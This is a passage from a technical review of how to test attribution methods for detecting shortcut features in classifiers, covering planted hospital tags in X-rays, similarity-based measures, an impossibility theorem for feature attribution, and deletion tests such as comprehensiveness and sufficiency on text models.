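A third reply is to use a real feature and plant only its correlation with the label. Weng and colleagues chose pacemakers, chest drains and rulers partly because coloured patches are much simpler. Achara and colleagues used patients' sex in X-rays and brain scans, which people generally cannot see in such images. This answers much of the objection but makes the right answer less certain, because patients with pacemakers differ from other patients in many ways, and a model may use one of those differences instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026)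 defends fully artificial data for a related reason: removing a feature from a natural input means replacing it with something else, which can also affect the model. Real and artificial features have different weaknesses in these tests, so passing with both is better evidence for a detector than passing twice with the same kind.

A test that uses real features is still unrealistic if the correlation is close to perfect. Of the levels in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, 75% is the nearest to the "Spielberg" example. At that level, the pacemaker edit changed the predictions by 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the balanced model, and the ruler edit changed them by 0.10, compared with 0.09. The pacemaker model did depend on the correlation, since its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.71 on balanced data, but its score was only slightly higher than the balanced model's. A tester who expects natural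 shortcuts to be weak should include weak planted shortcuts in the series and report the weakest one at which the detector's score still differs clearly from its score on the balanced model.

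## Measuring false alarms and shortcuts nobody named in advance

A planted shortcut shows whether a detector flags a feature that the model relies on, but the detector might flag that feature on any model. An attribution method that highlighted every hospital tag on every X-ray would score perfectly on models that use the tag, but it would also raise false alarms on models that ignore it. Testers therefore need to run the detector with the same inputs on two models, one that relies on the feature and one that doesn't.

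If the detector gives yes-or-no flags, two rates summarise the result:

detection rate = P(flag | the model relies on the feature),

false-alarm rate = P(flag | the model does not rely on the feature).

A flag is evidence of reliance only if the detector flags a feature more often in models that use it than in models that don't. If a detector flags the tag in 90% of the models that use it and 85% of the models that don't, a flag is very weak evidence that a model uses the tag. When real shortcuts are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low.

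### Confirming which model uses the feature

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such pairs of models for three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They planted three signals:

- *Tag*: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH".
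- *Stripe*: a pair of vertical stripes.
- *Blur*: a slight blurring of the background, which people can easily overlook.

Each signal marks a single class. For the tag in the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty group.

To check whether a model relies on a signal, Adebayo and colleagues compute a *spurious score*. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the marked class j. Then they add the signal and count how many of these inputs the model now assigns to j:

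spurious score = P(prediction with the signal added = j | prediction without it ≠ j).

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to groups other than pre-puberty. After a tester pastes the tag onto each one, the model assigns 180 of them to pre-puberty. The spurious score is 180/200 = 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.02.

A model that scores above 0.85 counts as a "spurious model", called a shortcut model here. A model counts as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Models in between belong to neither group, so the results don't show how the methods behave when a model only partly relies on a signal.

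The score counts only changes in the predicted class. If the tag raised the probability of "pre-puberty" from 5% to 35% on every X-ray but another group always remained more probable, the score would be 0 even though the model relied on the tag. A tester who needs a model that ignores the feature entirely should also measure the shift in probability, Δp.

### Measures for known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

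Adebayo and colleagues then compare explanations from the two models. Their *ideal explanation* puts all its weight on the signal. All three measures are similarity scores, but a high value is good for the first and bad for the other two.

- The *known spurious signal detection measure* (K-SSD) compares the shortcut model's explanation of an input that has the signal with the ideal explanation. A high value is good, because the method has found the signal.
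- The *cause-for-concern measure* (CCM) compares the two models' explanations of an input without the signal. This represents a developer who doesn't know about the signal and has no example of it. A high value is bad, because the shortcut model looks just like the normal one.
- The *false alarm measure* (FAM) compares the two models' explanations of an input with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model appears to use the signal too. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one, and here too a high value is bad.

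A high CCM means the developer gets no warning, but it doesn't always mean the method failed. A shortcut model may rely on the bones in untagged X-rays, just as a normal model does.

### Results for the tag and the blur

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays, averaged over five models of each kind. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

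| Method | Tag, K-SSD | Tag, CCM | Tag, FAM | Tag, FAM-GT | Blur, K-SSD | Blur, CCM | Blur, FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

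A tester who looked only at K-SSD for the tag would choose guided backpropagation, even though it has the worst values on the other three tag measures. The most useful comparison is between K-SSD and FAM-GT, because both use tagged images and the same ideal explanation, and only the model changes. If a method responded only to the model's reliance on the tag, the gap between the two scores would be large. The gap is 0.21 for integrated gradients and only 0.09 for the plain gradient. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the shortcut model and 0.76 on the normal one, so its heatmaps highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it.

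No method came close to the ideal explanation for the blur, even on the shortcut model. This may be partly because the ideal explanation covers the whole background, while a model could recognise the blur from a small part of it. The paper's appendix has a second set of blur scores for the hand X-rays, between 0.49 and 0.92, under the undefined label "SISM-GT". If that label refers to the same comparison as K-SSD, the two sets conflict, and the failure on blur is less certain than it appears in the main text.

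The concept activation method TCAV did better on false alarms. When testers supplied the tag or the stripe as a concept, its scores separated the shortcut model from the normal one without wrongly implicating the normal model. It missed the blur even when they supplied that as a concept. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the ulna, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. That is only weak evidence that the scores were the same, but it would have given a developer no reason to suspect the tag.

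One way around this is to let a program propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

Influence functions also depended on the choice of input. For a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag when the model relied on it, so a developer would have to pick a tagged image to see this. A standard quality check for such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. That share was higher for shortcut models, so anyone who relied on the check would have trusted the defective model more.

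### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups received a hint about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

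| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Shortcut model, no hint | Shortcut model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without the hint, participants did not conclusively reject the shortcut model with any of the methods. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3, the middle of the scale, for the shortcut model. With the hint, only participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. The hint also lowered the TCAV group's rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so some of their caution may have been general suspicion.

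The study measured the whole process from model to decision, which similarity scores can't do. But it doesn't show whether the process failed because the explanations contained no sign of the shortcut or because people missed it.

### Whether image similarity is a fair yardstick

All of Adebayo and colleagues' measures for heatmaps depend on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images in brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results. Identical images score 1, and they note that two images of random noise score almost 0. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

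By this rule, the CCM values of 0.35–0.39 for the tag mean that the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. That seems to contradict the conclusion that the heatmaps showed no sign of an unknown signal. The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the similarity between the heatmaps of two normal models that differ only in their random starting values. If those heatmaps also scored about 0.37, the difference between the shortcut model and the normal one would be ordinary variation. If they scored 0.8, the heatmaps would contain a clear sign of the shortcut, but a developer with only one model would have nothing to compare it with.

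Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more basic problem, which is that K-SSD and CCM can be nearly the same for a perfect attribution method and a useless one. They invented an ideal method, which highlights a planted stripe whenever the model uses it, and a useless one, which returns random noise. With SSIM as the similarity measure, K-SSD was 1.000 for the ideal method and 0.965 for the random one, and CCM was 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. A tester who saw only the random method's K-SSD would have thought the method excellent. The rule of thumb also doesn't hold from one set of images to another, since noise scored almost 0 in one study and above 0.96 in the other.

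SSIM can still help rank methods on the same images if the tester includes a random heatmap and a pair of normal models for reference, because the absolute values mean little without them.

Counting highlighted pixels is a simpler alternative. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained models to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. Their main measure is

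confounder sensitivity = (altered pixels among the 10% with the highest attribution) / (all altered pixels).

The score should be 0 for the model trained at 0% and should rise as the model relies more on the alteration. SHAP came closest to this pattern among the methods for explaining existing models. It did very well on the tag but had trouble with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside a patch. Attri-Net, a network that produces an attribution map for each disease and then classifies from the maps, was the most consistent overall. Guided backpropagation scored about the same at 0% as at the other levels, which looks like a high rate of false alarms.

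However, Sun and colleagues used only images on which adding the alteration changed the predicted class. At 0%, the model had never learned to associate the alteration with the disease, but the alteration still changed its prediction on these images. A heatmap that highlighted the alteration may therefore have been right. A cleaner test of false alarms would use images on which the alteration leaves the model's output unchanged.

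### Signs of a shortcut that people cannot see

Cardozo and colleagues replaced both SSIM and the human judge with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and has to say whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each planted signal, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't, all from different random starting values.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and label them by the kind of model.
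3. Train the second classifier on these explanations.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*.

A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. Because the score is an accuracy, researchers can use it to compare heatmaps with concept scores or influential examples, which they cannot do with SSIM. Among the invented methods, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.82 and the random ones scored 0.51.

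The tests of real methods used two sets of simple computer-generated pictures, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the signal. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients scored 1.00 for the square, 0.996 for the stripe and 0.987 for the noise. The scores were just as high on images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class the signal had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the shortcut, although they did not test this on other people. On pictures of flat shapes, the heatmaps scored 0.72–0.83 and influential examples scored 0.80–0.89. Concept scores were the least informative, at 0.57–0.74 across both sets.

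This suggests that participants in studies like the one with 200 people may fail because they can't interpret the explanations, even when the explanations contain the information. The result doesn't give developers a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the second classifier learned from 140 models that all involved the same signal and whose status was known. A developer with one model and an unnamed shortcut has no such collection. The two kinds of model also learned from different training data, so the classifier may have recognised some trace of that data that has little to do with whether a model relies on the signal.

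### Attribution to whatever stands out

A heatmap may also highlight a feature simply because it is easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. They created three versions of the data:

- *Confounded*: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- *Balanced*: half of each have it.
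- *No watermark*: none have it.

They trained 25 small image networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five starting points. The confounded models clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced models scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area,

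RIW = (mean attribution per pixel in the watermarked area) / (mean attribution per pixel in the whole image).

The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means it receives about 24% of the attribution. The RIW was typically about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it, regardless of which data the model was trained on. Across all the models, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%. The difference between confounded and balanced training was in the right direction and statistically significant, but too small for a developer to see in individual heatmaps.

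A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar heatmaps. This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed a photographer's watermark in a heatmap from a model that sorted pictures of horses and cars, and they concluded that the model relied on it. The watermark was associated with one class, but the heatmap could have looked much the same even if the model had ignored the watermark.

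A balanced model may be an imperfect control because it might also use the watermark. It might learn to subtract the watermark from the pixels underneath to make the animal easier to detect. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor*, meaning that it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model use other features. Attribution to a suppressor would correctly identify a feature the model uses, but a developer would be wrong to take that feature for a shortcut. The models trained without watermarks are not perfect controls either. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced test images, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their predictions.

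A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new models, which were about as accurate as the originals. The pictures contained the same information, but with Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area. The effect also reversed with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced models. One reason is that integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, bright pixels have a large multiplier under the usual coding and a small one under the reversed coding, whatever the model has learned.

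The result was similar when the shortcut was the overall brightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, yet for four of the five methods, attribution to brightness mostly depended on the test image's brightness. The exception was Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, which attributed more to brightness in altered images only when the model had learned from confounded data.

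All these models were small convolutional networks, and the methods ran on default settings, so the percentages may not hold for other models or settings. The design is still worth copying. If an edge filter finds a planted feature as well as the attribution method does, the feature is too conspicuous for us to learn much about the method from the test. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the image.

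Developers often take attribution to the background as a sign of a shortcut. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with computer-generated pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. In three of its six datasets, each sign appears where it would normally stand, so wildlife warnings have rural backgrounds and warnings about children have urban ones. In the other three, the background is random. Within each group, the datasets differ in how much the camera angle varies. Each dataset has 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images, and the researchers trained three networks on each.

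They expected a model to look beyond the sign for two reasons besides the background's connection with the label. It might use the sign's edge to judge how far the camera has distorted the sign, or to tell a round sign from a triangular one. An attribution method that spreads a little beyond the edge would then give some weight to the background. They conclude that background attribution can reflect properties of the data and the task as well as how well the model has learned. A tester should therefore compare the model's background attribution with that of a model trained on the same signs and camera angles but with random backgrounds.

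### What a theorem rules out

These experiments leave open the possibility that a better rule for reading the scores would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove that for some popular methods no rule can work on every model. The theorem concerns a tester who sees only the attribution scores for an input and must decide whether small changes to a feature would change the model's output. It has three main assumptions:

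- The method is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a baseline. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate contributions from each feature, each score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the tester cares about.
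- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose two models each have one feature, the brightness of a watermark from 0 to 1, and both output 0 at the baseline brightness of 0. The input has brightness 0.8. Model A's output rises to 0.4 at brightness 0.5 and then stays there. Model B's output is 0.2 at brightness 0.7, 0.4 at 0.8 and 0.6 at 0.9. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for both models, so the score doesn't show that a small change in the input's brightness has no effect on model A and a large effect on model B.

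The theorem extends this to many features and to any rule for interpreting the scores. Let *sensitivity* be the lowest detection rate over all models that respond to the feature, and *specificity* the lowest rate of correct all-clears over all models that don't. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule catches at least 90% of the cases for every model that responds to the feature, it also raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time on some models that ignore the feature, which is the same trade-off as random guessing.

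The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on any particular trained network. Training may never produce the models used in the proof. The theorem also concerns small changes, while a developer often wants to know the effect of removing a feature completely. In the example, the score of 0.4 is exactly the effect of removing the watermark. When many features interact, however, SHAP has to divide their joint effects among them, so a feature's score may not equal the effect of removing it. The theorem also assumes that features take a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent.

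Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether real networks avoid the problem. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attribution scores could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, so a method could fail it and still find a whole watermark.

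The theorem leaves other approaches open. The plain gradient is not complete, and it does identify sensitivity to small enough changes. If the model is linear, most attribution methods give the right answer. And a tester can always change the feature and run the model again. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random changes are enough to achieve a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

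where δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L limits how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. With the same values, reaching a sensitivity of 90% for ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for one suspected watermark, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a tester can't search a whole image this way for a shortcut that nobody has named.

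## Deleting the flagged tokens without retraining

The simplest way to change a feature and run the model again is to delete it. In a *deletion test*, a tester removes the parts of an input that a detector flagged and measures how much the output of the same, unchanged model moves. Nobody has to plant a shortcut or train a second model, so developers can run the test on any text classifier they already have. It takes three steps:

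1. Run the model on the original text, and note the class it predicts and the probability it gives that class.
2. Rank the tokens by the detector's scores, and delete or mask the top ones.
3. Run the model on what is left, and record the change in the probability of the original class.

The test began with images. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) reports that Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of pixels with noise in 2016, starting with the most important block. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels until none of the original image was left and measured the area under the resulting curve.

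### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two usual measures for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text x, and let R be the flagged tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R),

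sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

Good flags have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the flagged tokens lowers the model's confidence. They also have low sufficiency, because the model's confidence stays high when only those tokens remain.

In the invented sentence "Spielberg tells this old story with wonderful energy and charm", each of the ten words counts as one token. A model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, and a detector flags "Spielberg" and "wonderful". Without those two words, the probability is 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. With only those two words, the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

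A drop of 0.40 means little without a control, which is to delete two random words, repeat this for many pairs and average the resulting probabilities. If the average is 0.88, random deletion lowers the probability by 0.07, and deleting the flagged pair lowers it by 0.33 more than that. The control has to delete as many words as the detector flagged, because deleting half the sentence will usually cause a large drop whichever words are chosen.

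The result also depends on how many tokens the tester deletes, so it is better to try several numbers and plot a *perturbation curve*:

| Words deleted | p(positive), detector's order | p(positive), random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) summarises it as the average drop,

AOPC = (1/(K + 1)) Σ [p(x) − p(x without Rₖ)], summed from k = 0 to K,

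where Rₖ holds the tokens deleted by step k and R₀ is empty. DeYoung and colleagues use five steps: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the example, the detector's AOPC is (0 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.55)/4 = 0.30, and the random order's is 0.075. Sufficiency has its own AOPC, which averages over the same steps with only the top tokens kept.

The next table gives DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews for a network built on BERT. The agreement column gives the area under a precision–recall curve, which measures how well each ranking matches the passages that people marked.

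| Source of scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (AOPC) | Sufficiency (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, although it agreed with people hardly better than chance. Comprehensiveness favors LIME, though, because LIME also computes its scores by masking or deleting words.

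A large drop in probability doesn't show that the flagged tokens are a shortcut. In the example, deleting "Spielberg" lowers the probability by 0.25, and deleting "wonderful" as well lowers it by another 0.15. But deleting "wonderful" would lower the probability even in a model with no shortcuts. A detector that flagged only genuine features such as "wonderful", "energy" and "charm" could therefore score higher than one that flagged only "Spielberg", even though only the second found the shortcut. Testers should record the drop for each flagged token separately and decide on other grounds whether the task justifies using that token. They should also check whether the deletion changed the correct label, as deleting "not" often does.

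### Two cues that carry the same information

Deletion can also miss a shortcut that the model does use. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 if a review contains "Spielberg" or "Oscar" or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, the test gives:

| Deleted | p(positive) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | – |
| "Spielberg" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Oscar" | 0.80 | 0 |
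| Both | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A tester who deleted one word at a time would conclude that neither matters and would count a correct flag on "Spielberg" as a false alarm. Deleting both reveals the dependence, and comparing the joint drop with the single drops shows what kind it is:

interaction = drop(both) − drop("Spielberg") − drop("Oscar") = 0.75 − 0 − 0 = 0.75.

A positive interaction means that each word can substitute for the other. If the model needed both words to answer "positive", deleting either word or both would cause a drop of 0.75, and the interaction would be −0.75.

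Testing every pair of tokens is slow, since a 200-token review has 19,900 pairs, and it isn't enough if three words share the same role. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) instead ranks the tokens again after each round of masking. Once "Spielberg" is masked, "Oscar" is the only cue left, so a good attribution method will rank it first and the next round will mask it.

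Another solution is to choose texts with only one cue. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses film-review sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of sentiment words, and deletes that word. If a sentence had two, the second would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted. The study also does the reverse, adding a short clause with a sentiment word to sentences that have none. For "Spielberg", a tester would pick reviews that mention him but no awards or other famous names. This works only if the tester can guess what the other cues are.

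Redundancy can also make comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about which detector is better. Let the word "charming" add 0.15 to the probability in the example, so that a review with all three words gets 0.95. One detector flags "Spielberg" and another flags "charming":

| Flagged word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |
| "charming" | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |

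The detector that flags "charming" scores better on comprehensiveness, and the one that flags "Spielberg" scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of three common criteria. The third is *infidelity*, the mean squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how much each of many input changes will move the output. In the two-word example, scores of 0 for both words correctly predict the effect of deleting either word alone but are off by 0.75 when both are deleted. Scores of 0.375 each correctly predict the effect of deleting both words but are off by 0.375 for each single deletion. Which pair of scores has the lower infidelity depends on how often the tester deletes both words.

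Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons should count, so testers must justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness suits a tester who wants to know whether this prediction needed the word "Spielberg". Sufficiency is more useful to a developer worried about future reviews that mention Spielberg but no Oscar, because it shows that the name alone can produce a positive prediction.

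### Text that the model has never seen the like of

Deleting the flagged words from the example sentence leaves "tells this old story with energy and charm", which has no subject and resembles few sentences in the training data. If the probability falls, the model may have lost a cue it relied on, or it may be reacting to the unusual wording.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme case. BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explanation is then tested by replacing the word with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every altered input is then the same mask token, which the model was never trained to classify. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If the first model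 happens to give the mask token a probability of 0.30, the comprehensiveness of "awful" is 0.68. If the second gives it 0.90, the comprehensiveness is 0.08, even though both models learned the same thing about "awful".

Hase and colleagues think a common complaint about deletion tests, that nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar text caused the drop, is confused. They argue that for one trained model, replacing the features caused the drop, and that asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model. They object instead that people take a deletion score to reflect what the model learned from data, when it also depends on random starting values and design choices that nobody meant to measure. By this argument, a drop for "Spielberg" that varies widely between training runs is poor evidence of a shortcut, even if it is large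 in the model being tested.

The unfamiliar inputs even make it possible to manipulate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a program that detects cut-up texts and changes the model's output only for those. On reports of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of *random* attributions from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 58.2 on whole texts.

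### What to put in the gap

Testers have several ways to remove a token:

- *Erasure* takes the token out and closes the gap, which shortens the text and shifts every later word.
- A *mask token* marks the gap. Models such as BERT met it in their early training, when they learned to guess hidden words.
- An *unknown-word token* normally stands for words outside the model's vocabulary, so a model may treat it as a rare word or name.
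- A *zero vector* takes the place of the token's embedding.
- An *attention mask* leaves the token where it is but stops the rest of the network from using it.
- *Sampled words* come from a language model that fills the gap with likely words. The tester averages the predictions over them.

Hase and colleagues compared all of these methods except the unknown-word token. With each method, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, assuming that a model does better on inputs similar to its training data. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST2, with ten training runs each. The attention mask and the mask token did best. For BERT on SST2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token, and sampled words were regularly more than 10 points below the best option. For RoBERTa on SST2, erasure was up to 4.7 points below the attention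 mask.

However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar the altered text is to the model. A mask token shows where a word is missing, while erasing the word hides the gap, and a sampled replacement can introduce evidence for the wrong label. Some of these differences in accuracy may therefore come from the information in the altered text.

The choice can reverse a comparison between detectors. Imagine a model that relies on the names of famous directors in general, and a review that begins "Spielberg's superb film":

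| Replacement | Drop for "Spielberg" | Drop for "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sampled words | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A detector that ranks "Spielberg" first looks better with erasure, but one that ranks "superb" first looks better with sampled words, because the language model often replaces "Spielberg" with "Hitchcock" or "Scorsese" and so puts the shortcut back. Sarpong and Commey describe the underlying choice as whether to draw the missing value without regard to the rest of the input or from the values that are likely given the rest. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and a shortcut like this one isn't independent of its context.

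Researchers who study large language models have not settled on one method for removing tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces them with the end-of-text token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to them, because erasing them would change the positions of other tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and says that this avoids unfamiliar inputs. The dictionary example is a reason to doubt this for any model trained without mask tokens.

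*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical replacements, but that may not be enough when the models differ. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines a test on DNA models that replaces one letter at a time with "N". One model groups letters into longer tokens, and replacing 20 to 50 letters broke up these groups and multiplied its token count by 1.28 to 1.67. Its deletion curve is therefore not comparable with that of a model that uses single-letter tokens, whose token count did not change.

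The amount of text left has to match too. Some recent tests use *soft masking*, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score sᵢ. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more words and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Their correction raises each score to a power α, chosen so that

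(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share of the text that every method should keep. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keep 80% of the tokens on average, but with α = 3 they keep about 53%. In tests on Llama and Mistral models with this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

### Training the model to expect gaps

If unfamiliar gaps distort the test, the model can be trained on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text, with the same label, that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

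Training with gaps also changed which explanations looked best. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always leads to the same prediction when the other words vary. For normally trained BERT models, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency score, at 11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME. For models trained with gaps, LIME was better, at 27.1 against 31.0. Comprehensiveness fell for most methods. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that when the altered text is unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

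Madsen and colleagues use a similar method, *masked fine-tuning*. They leave half of each training batch whole and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on whole texts across 16 datasets. When every token was masked, normally trained models did worse than always picking the most common label, a clear sign that they could not handle such inputs. Masked fine-tuning removed this problem.

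Madsen and colleagues also test whether masked texts are still unfamiliar to the model, by comparing its internal activations on them with its activations on masked validation texts. A low p-value indicates that the texts are unfamiliar, but a high one doesn't prove that they are familiar. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently.

They then mask tokens in order of importance and measure the area between the model's performance curve and the curve for random masking. On SST2, the gradient's L2 norm scored 12.2%. Three methods with signs, which show whether a token counts for or against the prediction, scored 31.8% (integrated gradients), 51.6% (deleting one token at a time) and −3.7% (gradient times input, which was worse than random). Deleting one token at a time scored high partly because the method and the test both mask tokens. Integrated gradients scored only 13.7%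 without signs, because signs let a method remove all the evidence for one label and push the model towards the other.

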